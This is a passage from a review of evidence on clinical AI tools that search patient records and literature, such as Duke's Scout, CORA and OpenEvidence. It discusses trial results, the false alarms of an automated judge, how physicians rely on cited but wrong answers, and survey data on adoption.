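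The higher completeness score is encouraging, because omissions are the errors readers are least likely to notice. But the tasks were forms with named items, so Scout and the participants both had a list of what to look for. The tumour board form had fields for earlier treatments and their start and end dates, but none for heart function or the reason a treatment stopped. Someone could fill in every field for the invented patient and still leave out the fall in her ejection fraction to 40%.

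The accuracy result mainly rules out a large average loss, but an average can hide a few bad documents. A loss of 0.2 points, the lower end of the interval, would result if one document in 30 fell from 8 to 2 and the others stayed the same. People had also already checked the scored documents, so the scores don't show how often Scout's first answer was wrong.

The trial compared Scout with the record alone, so it can't show whether planning helped more than a single search would have. It took place at one health system, which had also developed the tool.

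### Errors by the automated judge

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare the claims in 70 of Scout's outputs with the patients' charts. It found 27 hallucinations (claims missing from the chart) and 24 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted or misrepresented it). Two-thirds of the outputs had neither.

Reviewers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Reviewers' finding |
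|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported, 6 unsupported |

So most of the claimed errors were the judge's own. In some cases it missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others it marked a fair summary as a mistake, or flagged the absence of information that nobody had asked for. None of the six claims that did lack support was a pure invention. Two were true but had no proper citation, and the rest involved outdated information or symptoms listed in the wrong category.

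False alarms matter more as real errors become rarer. Let *e* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *s* the share of those that the judge flags, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The error rate it reports is

*se* + *f*(1 − *e*)

In the five outputs, *e* was 3.2%, *s* was 100% and *f* was 6.1%, which gives a reported rate of 9.1%. Compare that with an imaginary lenient judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the errors:

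| True error rate | Reported by the Scout judge | Reported by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.5% |

The reported error rate for the same answers is almost six times as high under the stricter judge as under the other. If a developer removed two-thirds of the errors, the stricter judge's reported rate would fall by less than a quarter.

The five outputs may not be typical, since they averaged 3.4 flagged claims each, compared with 0.7 across all 70. The judge may also miss some errors. None were found among the 170 claims it approved, but the true error rate among approved claims could still be as high as about 1.8%, which would mean three missed errors for every six caught.

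The judge was likely to miss contradictions between a cited passage and the rest of the record, because it first compared each claim with the passage Scout had cited and checked the wider documents only if that passage didn't support the claim. If Scout had given the invented patient's ejection fraction as 60% and cited the later note, the judge would probably have passed the claim without checking the note that gives 40%. The judge did flag outdated information in the sample, so it can sometimes detect this problem. It wasn't designed to count omissions, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

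Human review can't catch wrong answers that an automated grader accepted if it covers only the answers the grader rejected. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, an automated grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed all 78, along with 38 pairs of answers in which rewording the question had changed the verdict. Such a review can identify correct answers that the grader rejected, but it left out most of the answers the grader had accepted, so any errors among those would have gone undetected.

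### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what doctors do with cited answers. Their system, CORA, searches a store of dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports. If the model judges the results insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again. CORA is a very simple planner because it decides when to search but has only one store to search.

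In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model unrelated to Duke's tool. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

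The study had no control group that reviewed the questions again without CORA. A second look probably explains little of the gain, though, because CORA was right in all 110 corrected cases.

What the physicians did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
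| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were good at rejecting wrong answers whose sources looked irrelevant. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and reverse causation could partly explain them. Physicians who were already persuaded by an answer might have rated its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

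Citations were still informative. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But those percentages imply that about 11 of its roughly 24 wrong answers seemed to have support, so a doctor who relied on citations to check the answers would have missed nearly half of the errors. The copied 60% in the invented patient's record is an error of this kind.

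CORA's physicians had to rate the sources, so the study can't show how often doctors look at them in ordinary work. Participants in the Scout trial were told to verify their documents. The trial measured their total time, but its results don't include how many sources they opened. Without that number, it is hard to say how much citations protect against errors in practice.

### Other studies and what they measured

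Few other studies compare types of search inside a hospital. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a 180-question test at a Japanese university hospital. Accuracy was 81.3% with fixed retrieval and 97.2% when the model could explore the documents interactively. About three-quarters of the gain came from 30 questions that involved filtering or counting. Fixed retrieval scored 16.7% on these questions, and the interactive agent scored 87.8%. A count is wrong if the search misses even one item. Fixed retrieval already scored 96.3% on simple lookups.

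Accuracy also depends on how much judgement a question requires. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports a prospective study at two institutions, in which a model used patients' records to answer questions for heart-procedure registries. It answered 96% of the simplest questions correctly, such as dates and names, but only 62% of the most ambiguous ones. Human abstractors agreed with each other 98% of the time. An overall score would have depended mostly on how many easy questions the registry contained.

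Other projects mainly measure users' impressions of a tool. *The Daily Dose* (2026) covers automatic summaries for a radiation oncology team. Respondents' estimates of time saved totalled about 560 minutes per day across the group, but they varied widely and didn't always mean less time reading charts. Some users complained of inaccuracies or irrelevant trial suggestions. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is the registration of a randomised trial of a summary tool built into record software. The trial's primary outcome is physician-reported workload.

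| Study | Type of system | Evidence on errors | Evidence on time or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Planner agent | Blinded scores for finished documents, model-graded claims | Time per case, workload |
| Chanda and colleagues | Repeated search of one store | Physicians' answers to set questions | None |
| *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* | Fixed retrieval and interactive agent | Answers to set questions | Response time |
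| *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* | Probably fixed, since abstractors chose the sources for each question | Registry answers | None |
| *The Daily Dose* | Automatic summaries | Users' comments | Users' estimates of time saved |
| UCLA | Summaries in record software | Not the primary outcome | Reported workload |

None of the completed studies counted treatment errors in actual care or measured whether patients did better. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend trials at several centres, within normal clinical work, with safety and errors as the priority outcomes. The evidence for agents is even more limited. Fan and colleagues found that the studies in their review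 mostly relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert evaluations.

### Use has grown without that evidence

Clinicians' use of AI has grown very quickly, at least for literature search, which suggests that hallucinations and omissions are not blocking adoption. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, a retrieval tool for medical literature. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are probably less able to spot a wrong answer. The study didn't examine errors or effects on patients.

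Surveys support the same conclusion. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. More than 80% used AI professionally, twice the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, used AI every day. These figures cover every kind of AI, including tools that draft notes, so they provide little information about planner agents.

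Tools that search patient records are newer. Alongside the trial, Duke let 213 staff use Scout between late September and the end of December 2025. They submitted 6,641 queries, and by the end about 70 people were using it each week. More than half of the queries were for broad summaries of a chart, and 567 (8.5%) were for help with clinical reasoning or decisions. Users rated only 277 answers, giving 62.5% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 and 14% the lowest score.

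Doctors still worry about errors. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said validation of safety and efficacy was important for bringing AI into their practice, and 86% said the same of privacy assurances. Clear rules on liability ranked highest among regulatory actions that would build trust, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026). Accuracy concerns seem to affect how doctors want to use these tools more than whether they use them.

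Validation is difficult for a single clinic. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians tried Libretto, a tool that extracts research data from charts, and weren't sure how they would know if it was accurate enough. The standard method is to label a sample of charts by hand and compare, which takes much of the time the tool is meant to save. One participant checked prompts on about five patients at a time. A check of five patients would miss an error that affects one patient in 20 about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The clinicians also noted that projects might resolve conflicting information differently, so a team would have to agree on a rule for cases like the invented patient's two ejection fractions before it could score the tool's answer.
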